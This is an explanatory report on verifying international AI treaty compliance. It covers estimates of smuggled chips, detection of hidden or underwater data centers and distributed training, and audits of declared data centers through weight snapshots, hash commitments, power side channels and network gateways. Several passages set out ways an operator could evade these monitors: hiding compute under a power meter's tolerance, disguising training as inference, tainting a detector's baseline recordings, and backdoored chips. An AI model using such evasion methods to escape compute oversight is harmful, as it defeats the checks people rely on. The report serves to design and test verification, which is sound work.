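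Epoch AI, a research group, reached that figure in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a median of about 530,000. It also estimated the size of China's black market from the number of dealers and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. The two ranges overlap a good deal, which gives the estimates some support. But the first depends heavily on a guess, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. If they detect 80 per cent, the true total is not far above the known cases.

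Customs records are a separate way to check for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). Smuggling would explain the gap, though customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other roughly 50,000 chips, which are enough to matter on their own.

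Such figures are weak evidence of how the Chinese government would behave under a treaty, because it never agreed to the American controls, and selling the chips is legal inside China. They are better evidence that paperwork checks can fail, since suppliers and auditors accepted documents and equipment that looked right. The public learned of the alleged schemes a year or two after most of the shipments.

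### Passing the test and breaking the rule

Volkswagen, a large and respected German carmaker, did something similar with software. From the late 2000s until 2015 it sold diesel cars that could detect an official emissions test. In the laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. When the engine software detected these conditions, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

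The regulators' test could not have exposed Volkswagen's deception, because every car passed it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The group expected to show that diesels could be clean, but a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in a California laboratory. After the engineers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, when American regulators were threatening to withhold approval for its next models, and pleaded guilty in 2017.

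The engineers needed only an ordinary car and a way to measure it in ordinary use, not the source code or any suspicion of fraud. Outsiders can test an AI model in much the same way if the company sells access to it. But they can't buy access to a model that a company keeps for its own staff. An evaluator who visits the company has to find out whether the model they are shown is the one the company uses, which is a hard technical problem.

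### Outside checks, present and planned

Several governments and companies have recently begun to add checks by people outside the company.

| Check | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can demand documents, test general-purpose models and impose fines | Law; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Law in force |
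| New York's RAISE Act | Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Law from January 2027 |
| Illinois audit law | Audits of frontier developers | Law; audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Voluntary; September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026 |

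The EU has the strongest powers. Its fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and its evaluators can ask for access to the model. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the EU's code of practice, which gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. But the Act covers models that companies put on the European market and exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a secret project for a defence ministry.

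President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it morally binding, but it has no legal force, as the Indian business outlet NDTV Profit noted. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, who would be present while it trained and tested its models. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could see much more than an annual auditor, but their value will depend on who pays them, what they may enter without asking, and whether they can report to anyone except the company.

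Auditors also need specific requirements to check, because judging a company against the original wording of its commitments would leave the result open to interpretation. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that the company, or a firm it hires, should first turn each commitment into specific controls, as companies already do for financial accounts. A promise to protect model weights might become a rule that two named people must approve every copy, which a reviewer can check against the access log. Even a good audit would reassure mainly the government that received it. None of the checks in the table gives a foreign government a right to see the evidence, so Beijing would learn only what the Americans chose to share about a clean audit in Illinois.

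### From a company's deception to a dispute between states

If an American company hid a forbidden training run from the US government, the United States would give its treaty partners a false declaration, even though every official who worked on it was honest. Under customary international law, a state is not usually responsible for what a private company does on its own initiative. It is responsible if it directed the company, and it can also breach a separate duty to make its companies comply. Any workable AI treaty would have to impose that duty, because companies own most of the chips, so the United States would probably be in breach without knowing it.

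Governments can act quickly once they know about a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release, and Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) records that Anthropic suspended access. But anyone could see that Fable 5 existed, whereas the government depends on company reports for models that stay inside a company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the companies write these summaries themselves.

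A government may also know that a company is breaking the rules and ignore it because the company is useful. Volkswagen's home state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of the votes in the company. American prosecutors did not accuse the state of taking part in the fraud, but a foreign regulator would have had reason to wonder how hard German officials were looking. Governments also want incompatible things from the same companies. On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced a case against a network that had smuggled Nvidia chips to China, and on the same day Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips there (The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026)). A Chinese official could reasonably have asked which announcement represented American policy. Washington has since moved towards tighter controls. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to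 China* (2026) describes a rule that will require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five more countries, with an exception for some American firms.

Lastly, a rival may blame a government that neither knew about a company's violation nor chose to ignore signs of it. The United States has accused leading Chinese AI companies of military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. If one of them trained a forbidden model on smuggled chips, many in Washington would assume that Beijing had ordered it, and Beijing would find it very hard to prove that it hadn't.

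Suppose, for illustration, that Washington puts the chance that Beijing is cheating at 0.20, and the chance that Beijing is honest but has a rogue company at 0.10. American intelligence then finds a hidden data center, which it had an even chance of finding in either case. The chance that Beijing is cheating rises to 0.67, which leaves a one-in-three chance that it is honest. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, Washington would then leave the agreement if the chance of detection were 0.5, but not if it were 0.9.

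Now suppose that Beijing finds the data center first and reports it. An honest government might do this half the time, and a cheating one, which would be giving up its own project, one time in twenty. The chance that Beijing is cheating then falls to 0.17, slightly lower than before the discovery. A government that can inspect its own companies and is willing to report them can therefore defend itself against blame better than it could by denying involvement. Neither Washington nor Beijing yet has a general system for finding such violations.

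## How large an AI project could be hidden?

A government looking for an undeclared data center can search for the building, the electricity it uses or the chips inside it. All three searches have a good chance of finding a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but a site with 100 could look like an air-conditioned shop from the street. Most evidence about where detection fails between those sizes comes from engineering estimates and from data centers that nobody was trying to hide.

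### What outsiders can see

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data center needs more cooling equipment as its computing power grows. This equipment is the clearest sign of a data center in a satellite photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but would need tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove 10 megawatts (MW) of heat. Few buildings of that size have either. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

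A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents produces about 1 MW of heat and can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes like those on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites that nobody has tried to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, and that detection gets much harder below that. The figure is based on a single test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Since the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the true limit could be somewhat lower. Intelligence agencies may also have better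 methods than public researchers.

A high detection rate is not enough for a search of a whole country, because the program may also flag ordinary buildings. If it screened a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, analysts would have 10,000 false leads to check.

Electricity records could shorten that list. A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. If a check of these records also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of buildings, and its errors were independent of the satellite program's, only about 100 buildings would be wrongly flagged by both. The real number would be higher, because many other businesses draw steady power too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency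 mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. A 100-chip site draws 100 kilowatts, and at that load it would look similar to millions of American businesses.

Satellite imagery also needs less cooperation than electricity records do. The 2024 paper *Verification methods for international AI agreements* counts methods that need little or no access to the suspected country as national technical means, and satellites are the main example. Inspectors can read electricity records only if the utility or its government lets them, so these records would be most useful under a treaty that guaranteed access.

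Other methods are better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one. Sensors can detect vibration from compressors and fans, even underground ones, but only from nearby. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little about a single large site, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the building's internal network.

### When a state tries to hide the site

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that this estimate is very uncertain. It is based on reasoning about what each method can detect, not on trials in which inspectors searched for hidden sites.

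A site that generates its own power doesn't appear in a utility's records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A state with such reactors might therefore be able to power a large site in secret. The paper also says that methods for finding underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other underground facilities.

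Concealment also makes combining detection methods less useful. If satellites and electricity records each had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a site, together they would have a 75 per cent chance. But an underground site with its own generator could escape both. If every site that escaped one method also escaped the other, the combined chance would still be 50 per cent.

Purchases are a more independent source of evidence, because even a hidden data center has to be equipped. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that data centers need many specialised components besides chips, so records from the suppliers of those components could help to reveal a hidden site. It also recommends infrared images and inspections of suspect sites, but says both are likely to work poorly against data centers that are underwater or otherwise hidden by people who keep secrets well.

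### Data centers under the sea

Seawater cools an underwater data center, so there are no cooling towers for a satellite to find. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could use such a data center to train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Companies have already put small data centers on the seabed. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, using 240 kilowatts, and the Chinese company Highlander runs commercial ones off Hainan. A frontier site would need far more power, about 150 to 200 MW, spread over 75 to 100 capsules. Each capsule would use about 2 MW, more than any independently verified underwater unit. Teague and colleagues still think power and cooling are both manageable, since undersea cables routinely carry loads several times larger.

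Maintenance is much harder underwater. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would stop about every half hour. On land, a technician can clean an optical fibre or reseat a connector within minutes. With current underwater designs, a crew would first have to lift the whole capsule out of the sea.

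Servers seem to last longer underwater. Those in Microsoft's capsule failed at about one eighth of the rate of similar servers on land, probably because the capsule was full of dry nitrogen and nobody was inside to knock anything loose. But these conditions would not prevent faults in the optical links between chips, which Teague and colleagues regard as arguably the most severe reliability problem. A state could install many spare chips and connections instead of making repairs. This would be slow and expensive, so it would make sense only for a state that cared most about secrecy.

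An underwater site would be hard to detect once it was running. In most open coastal water, currents would disperse the heat, so the surface would warm by less than its temperature naturally varies. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the electrical equipment from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency.

Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the capsules would need similar shipyards, which satellites can watch. About 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the required power cables. These ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help find any that stop. Repairs would also keep bringing vessels back to the same spot. The main gap is that a cable laid before the treaty took effect, or one that looked like part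 of a commercial project, might attract no attention.

Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are a less likely way to cheat than underground ones or data centers that look like ordinary industrial buildings, both of which are easier to build and maintain. Underwater sites therefore probably do little to increase the size of the project a state could hide.

### Counting the missing chips

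Inspectors can also estimate how large a hidden project could be by working out how many chips are unaccounted for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to stay unaccounted for, and they use that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

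A hidden cluster that large is unlikely, because one party would have to own all the missing chips and put them in the same place. But the bound isn't firm, because a company known to own chips can still lie about where they are. Chips are also hard to locate from public sources. When Epoch AI used such sources to catalogue the largest AI data centers, it found sites holding only 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) similarly lists more than 500 systems, which it estimates are 10 to 20 per cent of all that exist. Treaty inspectors should do much better, because they could demand declarations and customer records and then visit the sites.

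Nobody has tested how much better. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape a treaty like the one the institute has drafted, but stresses that nobody knows. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July, describes a future in which the United States and China regulate AI together. It estimates that they could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan. If the other 1.5 per cent came out of today's 20.2 million chips, it would be about 300,000, within the MIRI researcher's range. The number would be larger by the time the plan begins, because the world would have more chips. Both estimates come from people who favour such an agreement, which is a reason for some caution.

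The true figure could be higher, because Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is above the top of the MIRI researcher's range. But the two figures measure different things, since chips that American officials have lost track of may be in data centers that the Chinese government knows about and could declare.

The hidden stock of chips would probably be largest when the treaty took effect. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, nobody could add to the hidden stock afterwards, and the chips already in it would gradually wear out. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. The amount a state could hide therefore depends heavily on how long it had to prepare before inspectors began counting chips.

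### What a hidden site could train

Whether a given number of missing chips matters depends on the treaty's cap. At the earlier rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100, a site with 100,000 of them reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. The table repeats the calculation for smaller sites. If a hidden site ran at half this efficiency, all the times would double.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
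|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–200 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners | 290 days | 79 years |

Within a month, a site with 1,000 chips could exceed the cap of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, and satellites would probably miss it. The same site would need eight years to exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP, and inspectors would have more than nine months to find even a site with 10,000 chips. A site with 100,000 chips would need 290 days to exceed the caps of 10^27 FLOP proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. Physical detection is therefore reasonably well suited to enforcing a high cap but poorly suited to a low one.

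The time a state would need to reach 10^26 FLOP varies widely across the MIRI researcher's range. If 10,000 H100-equivalents escaped and one state held them all, it would need 290 days. With 500,000, it would need six days, and inspectors would have almost no chance of stopping the run once it had begun. Their only real opportunity would be while the state was gathering the chips and building the site.

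A secret project could break the cap long before it gained a decisive advantage. Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the AI Futures Project's calculation, a secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. That would give inspectors much more time than the table suggests, but the estimate depends on forecasts of AI progress that nobody can check yet.

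### Training spread over many sites

These times assume that all the chips are in one place. Developers prefer this because chips exchange huge amounts of data during training, and the links inside a data center are thousands of times faster than an ordinary internet connection. Newer methods need much less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes and continue from the result.

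Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator to estimate how much training compute such methods could provide if no site had more than the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would allow without monitoring. In the simulations, a developer with ordinary internet connections could exceed 10^24, 10^25 and even 10^26 FLOP within two years. None of the sites would be large enough to stand out in satellite images or electricity records.

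Spreading the work in this way is inefficient. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so combining a large number of them wastes some of the computation. Each small site also has limited memory, which restricts the size of the model. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, Rahman puts the cost at about three times that of using a single large site. Increasing a distributed run from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, a factor of 100, multiplies the hardware cost by more than 2,000. Even then, the model would be too small for so much training, so it would be only about as good as one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP at a single, well-designed site. Distributed training is therefore a much more serious problem for a low cap than for a high one.

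The simulator extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. Rahman says its assumptions are mostly pessimistic, and the one recent test supports this. In 2026 the developers of the model Covenant-72B compressed the data passing between sites by a factor of 146 with almost no loss of quality. The simulator had assumed a factor of 16, and Rahman raised it to 150 after seeing this result. Distributed training may therefore already be cheaper than some older estimates imply, and large companies such as Google are still improving it.

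Rahman also cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov, who considered joining 23 large data centers with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. The data centers would draw 10 gigawatts in total, or more than 400 megawatts each on average. Satellites could easily find sites of that size, but inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were being used for the same model.

*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) proposes a change to MIRI's draft treaty for small sites. A group of chips would also need registration if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would prevent anyone from staying under the limit by using slower chips with plenty of memory. According to MIRI, secretly training a frontier-scale model would then cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites.

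MIRI expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, so somebody would probably report it or an inspector would find evidence linking one site to the others. This argument is convincing for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but much less so for a run just above 10^24 FLOP, which would need far fewer sites, so far fewer people would know about them.

### Better chips and better methods

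Even a perfect search for sites above 10 MW would become less useful over time, because developers could do more with 10 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that the performance per watt of AI chips is growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, after three years a 10 MW site with the newest chips would do the work of about 41,000 H100s instead of 10,000. A treaty could largely prevent this by tracking new chips, since a state that could not obtain them would have to keep using its old ones.

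Better algorithms are harder to stop, because a state can run them on chips it already has. Koopmanschap and Barten give no estimate of how fast algorithms are improving, but even moderate rates would have a large effect. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, which now needs 290 days to train a model at 10^26 FLOP, could train an equally capable one in 36 days after three years. If the compute fell by two thirds every year instead, training would take 11 days. The compute needed for that capability would fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in a little under seven years at the slower of these illustrative rates, and in just over four at the faster rate.

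Astral Codex Ten argues that once a dangerous system can be trained on hardware a university might own, no agreement between rivals who distrust each other will work, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. A research ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose might delay the point at which so little hardware is enough.

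## How can the use of declared data centers be checked?

Inspectors who know about a data center still have to find out what its chips are doing. A large hall could exceed a low cap within hours, so an occasional visit would show very little. Inspectors need evidence that the declared work happened as the operator described it. They also need evidence that the chips did nothing else, which is much harder to establish. Researchers tested some of the methods on real chips in 2026, but the main tests of power sensors each used a single chip, and much of the rest is still at the design stage.

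### Following one training run

Suppose a company keeps 100,000 H100s in a monitored hall under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It declares a training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap, which would occupy 1,000 of the chips for about 23 days. It says the other 99,000 are doing inference for customers.

Inspectors begin by counting the chips, noting their serial numbers, sealing the servers and installing cameras. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, governments could start physical inspections immediately if they granted access. A later recount of randomly chosen servers would show whether chips that the company had written off as defective were still in the building, but it would not show what the chips had computed.

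*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, proposes a system of records and spot checks for declared data centers that later designs still draw on. Under this system, the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, briefly freezes the chip at random moments and saves the part of the model's weights held in its memory. If operators could predict these moments, they could load harmless weights just beforehand.

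The company keeps the saved weights, and the inspectors get only a hash of them, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Anyone with the file can recalculate the hash, and the slightest change to the file produces a different one, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

The company also keeps a transcript of the run, which consists of its settings, its training data in order, and regular copies of the whole model, called checkpoints. It gives the inspectors hashes of all this, which reveal nothing but prevent the company from changing its account later. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Shavit suggests hashing the data and settings before training starts, when the company can't yet know which weights the chips will save and so can't invent a false history that ends in them. This is harder with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from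 its own attempts, because nobody can list those attempts in advance.

Finally, the inspectors pick random stretches of the run, and the company takes the original files to a computer that both sides trust. The computer confirms that the files match the hashes, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, compares the results, and checks that the run obeyed the rules. The inspectors learn the outcome but never see the data or the model. If the company had carried on to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, some chips would hold snapshots from the later part of the run, and the company could not produce an honest transcript that explained them and stayed under the cap.

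A company could split one long run into several short ones and describe them as unrelated. To counter this, Shavit also proposes that every run start from weights produced by an agreed random-number generator. The weights of a partly trained model could not pass for these.

### How many samples are enough?

Inspectors can't repeat everything, since that would take as much computing as the original work. Random sampling makes the job manageable. If 1 per cent of the recorded work is false, each randomly chosen item has a 99 per cent chance of being true, so the chance that 300 independent samples include at least one false item is

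1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95.

The same 300 samples are enough whether the company has ten thousand records or ten billion, but detecting misreporting in a smaller share of records takes more samples. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 samples would catch misreporting of 0.1 per cent of records with 96 per cent confidence.

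In a year, 100,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP of useful work, and 1 per cent of that is more than twelve times the cap. A single run of 10^24 FLOP would be 0.08 per cent of the year's work. If every record covered the same amount of computing, inspectors would need to sample about 3,800 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding part of that run.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a false item whenever they test one. If reruns exposed only half of the false items tested, 300 samples would have a 78 per cent chance of revealing at least one, instead of 95 per cent.

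The most serious limitation is that inspectors can sample only recorded jobs. If the company had disabled logging on 1,000 chips, inspectors could repeat every recorded job without finding a false one. Shavit therefore adds a random sample of chips, which inspectors would check for snapshots and signs of tampering.

His formula can be used to estimate how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Only snapshots taken after a run passes the cap can reveal a violation. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP and a forbidden run continues to twice that, 386 H100s at full speed could do the part above the cap in 30 days. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 367 of them will hold evidence, which is 0.37 per cent of the chips in the hall. Inspectors would have to examine 627 chips a month, or about 7,600 a year, for a 90 per cent chance of finding one that does. With a cap of around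 10^26 FLOP, about 60 a year would be enough.

Shavit also estimated that using this method worldwide to catch runs of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips would take about 232,000 inspections a year. That would require 232 inspectors if each examined 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would require roughly ten times as many inspections.

### What a power meter can show

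Every calculation uses electricity, so a meter that the inspectors own could reveal work that the company left out of its records. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that an operator could hide a great deal of work even from a perfect meter. This is because the energy needed for an operation depends on the numbers involved, the precision, the voltage and where the data sits in memory, and the operator controls all of these.

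Suppose, as a simplified example, that inspectors know only that each declared operation uses between 0.8 and 1.0 units of energy. If the operator runs the declared work at 0.8, it can use another 0.2 units per operation without exceeding what inspectors would regard as normal. If a hidden operation needs 0.5 units, the operator can run 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, hidden operations for every declared one, provided that the chips have enough spare time. It could hide still more by saving energy on fans and idle equipment.

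Kimpson and colleagues used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate an upper limit on the work an operator could hide from inspectors who rely on power readings. In the worst case, the limit was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a less precise number format that runs faster. This limit is deliberately cautious, but they also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 when they let the inspectors rerun the declared work and imposed several other restrictions on the operator.

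Even a fraction of 0.059 would be too much under a low cap. If the same fraction applied to 100,000 H100s, the operator could hide 10^24 operations about every two days. Measuring total power is therefore useful for confirming that a hall is nearly idle or for enforcing a high cap, but not for enforcing a cap of 10^24 operations in a busy hall of this size.

### Recognising the work from its pattern

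The current a chip draws also rises and falls in a pattern that depends on the type of work. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because the chip updates the model's weights in each step, which it never does in inference.

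Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. They tested each disguise against a detector trained on the others. Three were caught almost every time, but the fourth often escaped until they added a test designed for it. All four slowed the training, by 28 to 69 per cent, so even a successful disguise would delay a cheat.

A detector of this kind has to be trained on examples of cheating. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same model of chip but trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, to raise an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test that alternated short bursts of training with declared inference, it caught all 188 bursts, typically within three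 seconds.

The detector's weakness is the recording of permitted work, because the company controls the chip while the inspectors make the recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed the best-hidden training entirely. It gave no sign of a fault and still caught undisguised training, so inspectors who tested it with undisguised training would have thought it was working. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings closely, make them over several days, and test the detector with training that closely resembles the permitted work.

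The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but if 100,000 sensors performed the same way, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Even a correct alarm would show only that the chip had done something undeclared, which might be an honest mistake. Kimpson's test used one model with 168 million parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of a large commercial model, and the disguises were not designed to defeat his detector. An AI company's real inference would also be much more varied than the inference in his test.

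### Watching the cables

A company that trains a forbidden model inside a monitored hall still needs to get the model, or its answers, out. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a gateway on every cable between the hall and the outside world. The gateway would hash all the traffic, and the company would keep the original data. Inspectors could then choose any hash and demand the data behind it, and the company would have to match that data to a declared job.

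The gateway would also remove places where a message could be hidden. It would overwrite the optional fields in each data packet and release the packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carried almost no information. Both sides could check the gateway without trusting a processor that the other had built, because a passive glass splitter would send each of them a copy of the light passing through the fibre.

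Nobody had built the gateway when Cankaya and colleagues described it in June. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would not stop forbidden work inside the hall or an employee walking out with a drive in a pocket, so guards and searches would still be necessary.

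A simpler option is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection is enough to send answers to customers but too slow for normal large-scale training. The method needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code. However, one group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP by itself in about seven and a half months, although reaching 10^26 would take 62 years. Distributed training would also weaken the limit.

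### Six layers of evidence

No single method covers everything, so researchers recommend combining several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, describes six layers, each of which could in principle verify a whole agreement by itself. The table shows which deception each layer seems best able to expose in a declared data center.

| Layer | What inspectors would use | Deception it could expose | Main weakness |
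|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code, data and model a chip used | A false description of a job | Someone may have compromised the chip |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | A forbidden job under a permitted name | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors and reruns | Power or heat readings, and repeated samples of declared work | Work missing from the records | Readings are imprecise |
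| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Anything that staff know about | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Staff answers to agreed questions | Inconsistent cover stories | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Plans and orders to cheat | Other states can't easily check the evidence |

As with satellite images and electricity records, combining layers helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the first three layers has a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time. But if there is also a one-in-five chance that the operator has found a single trick that defeats all three, the overall chance of catching the violation falls from 97 to 78 per cent. A fourth layer with the same vulnerability would barely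 raise it.

Such shared weaknesses are quite likely. Reruns and sensors both depend on an honest record of the declared work. A hidden flaw in a widely used chip could corrupt both the records it signs and a rerun on another chip of the same type. The three layers that depend on people could all fail if only a few trusted employees knew about the violation. An agreement should therefore call for chips, sensors and software from different suppliers where possible, and for different people to check each layer.

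### A computer that both sides trust

Reruns need a computer that won't leak the company's secrets or give the inspectors false results. Shavit called this a trusted cluster, and Baker and colleagues describe a possible version, a small data center with two rings of security. The inspectors would supply the chips, guard them and run the tests in an inner room. The company, or someone it trusted, would control the outer room, block radio signals and search everyone who left. It would allow only an agreed amount of information out, such as a simple pass or fail, which is too little to contain a stolen model.

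Some designs would use special-purpose hardware to connect this building to the hall. According to Cankaya and colleagues, an Oxford report by Harack and colleagues (2025), *Verification for International AI Governance*, proposes a "digital perimeter" that makes hashed commitments to a data center's traffic. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway builds on this idea. A device that only copies and hashes data can be much simpler than an AI chip, so both governments could examine it more easily.

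The inspectors might still distrust the trusted cluster's chips. To repeat a job exactly, they need the same type of chip the company used. One government may suspect that the other has persuaded the manufacturer to add a backdoor, a hidden function that makes a false record pass the test. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique good enough to rule out such tampering by a highly capable state.

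To get around this, inspectors could have the company convert its code to run on chips from a supplier the inspectors trust, although the results would match only approximately. They could also imitate the suspect chip in software, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computation, so a job that took one chip an hour would take more than a year on a comparable machine. That might be acceptable for a few very small samples.

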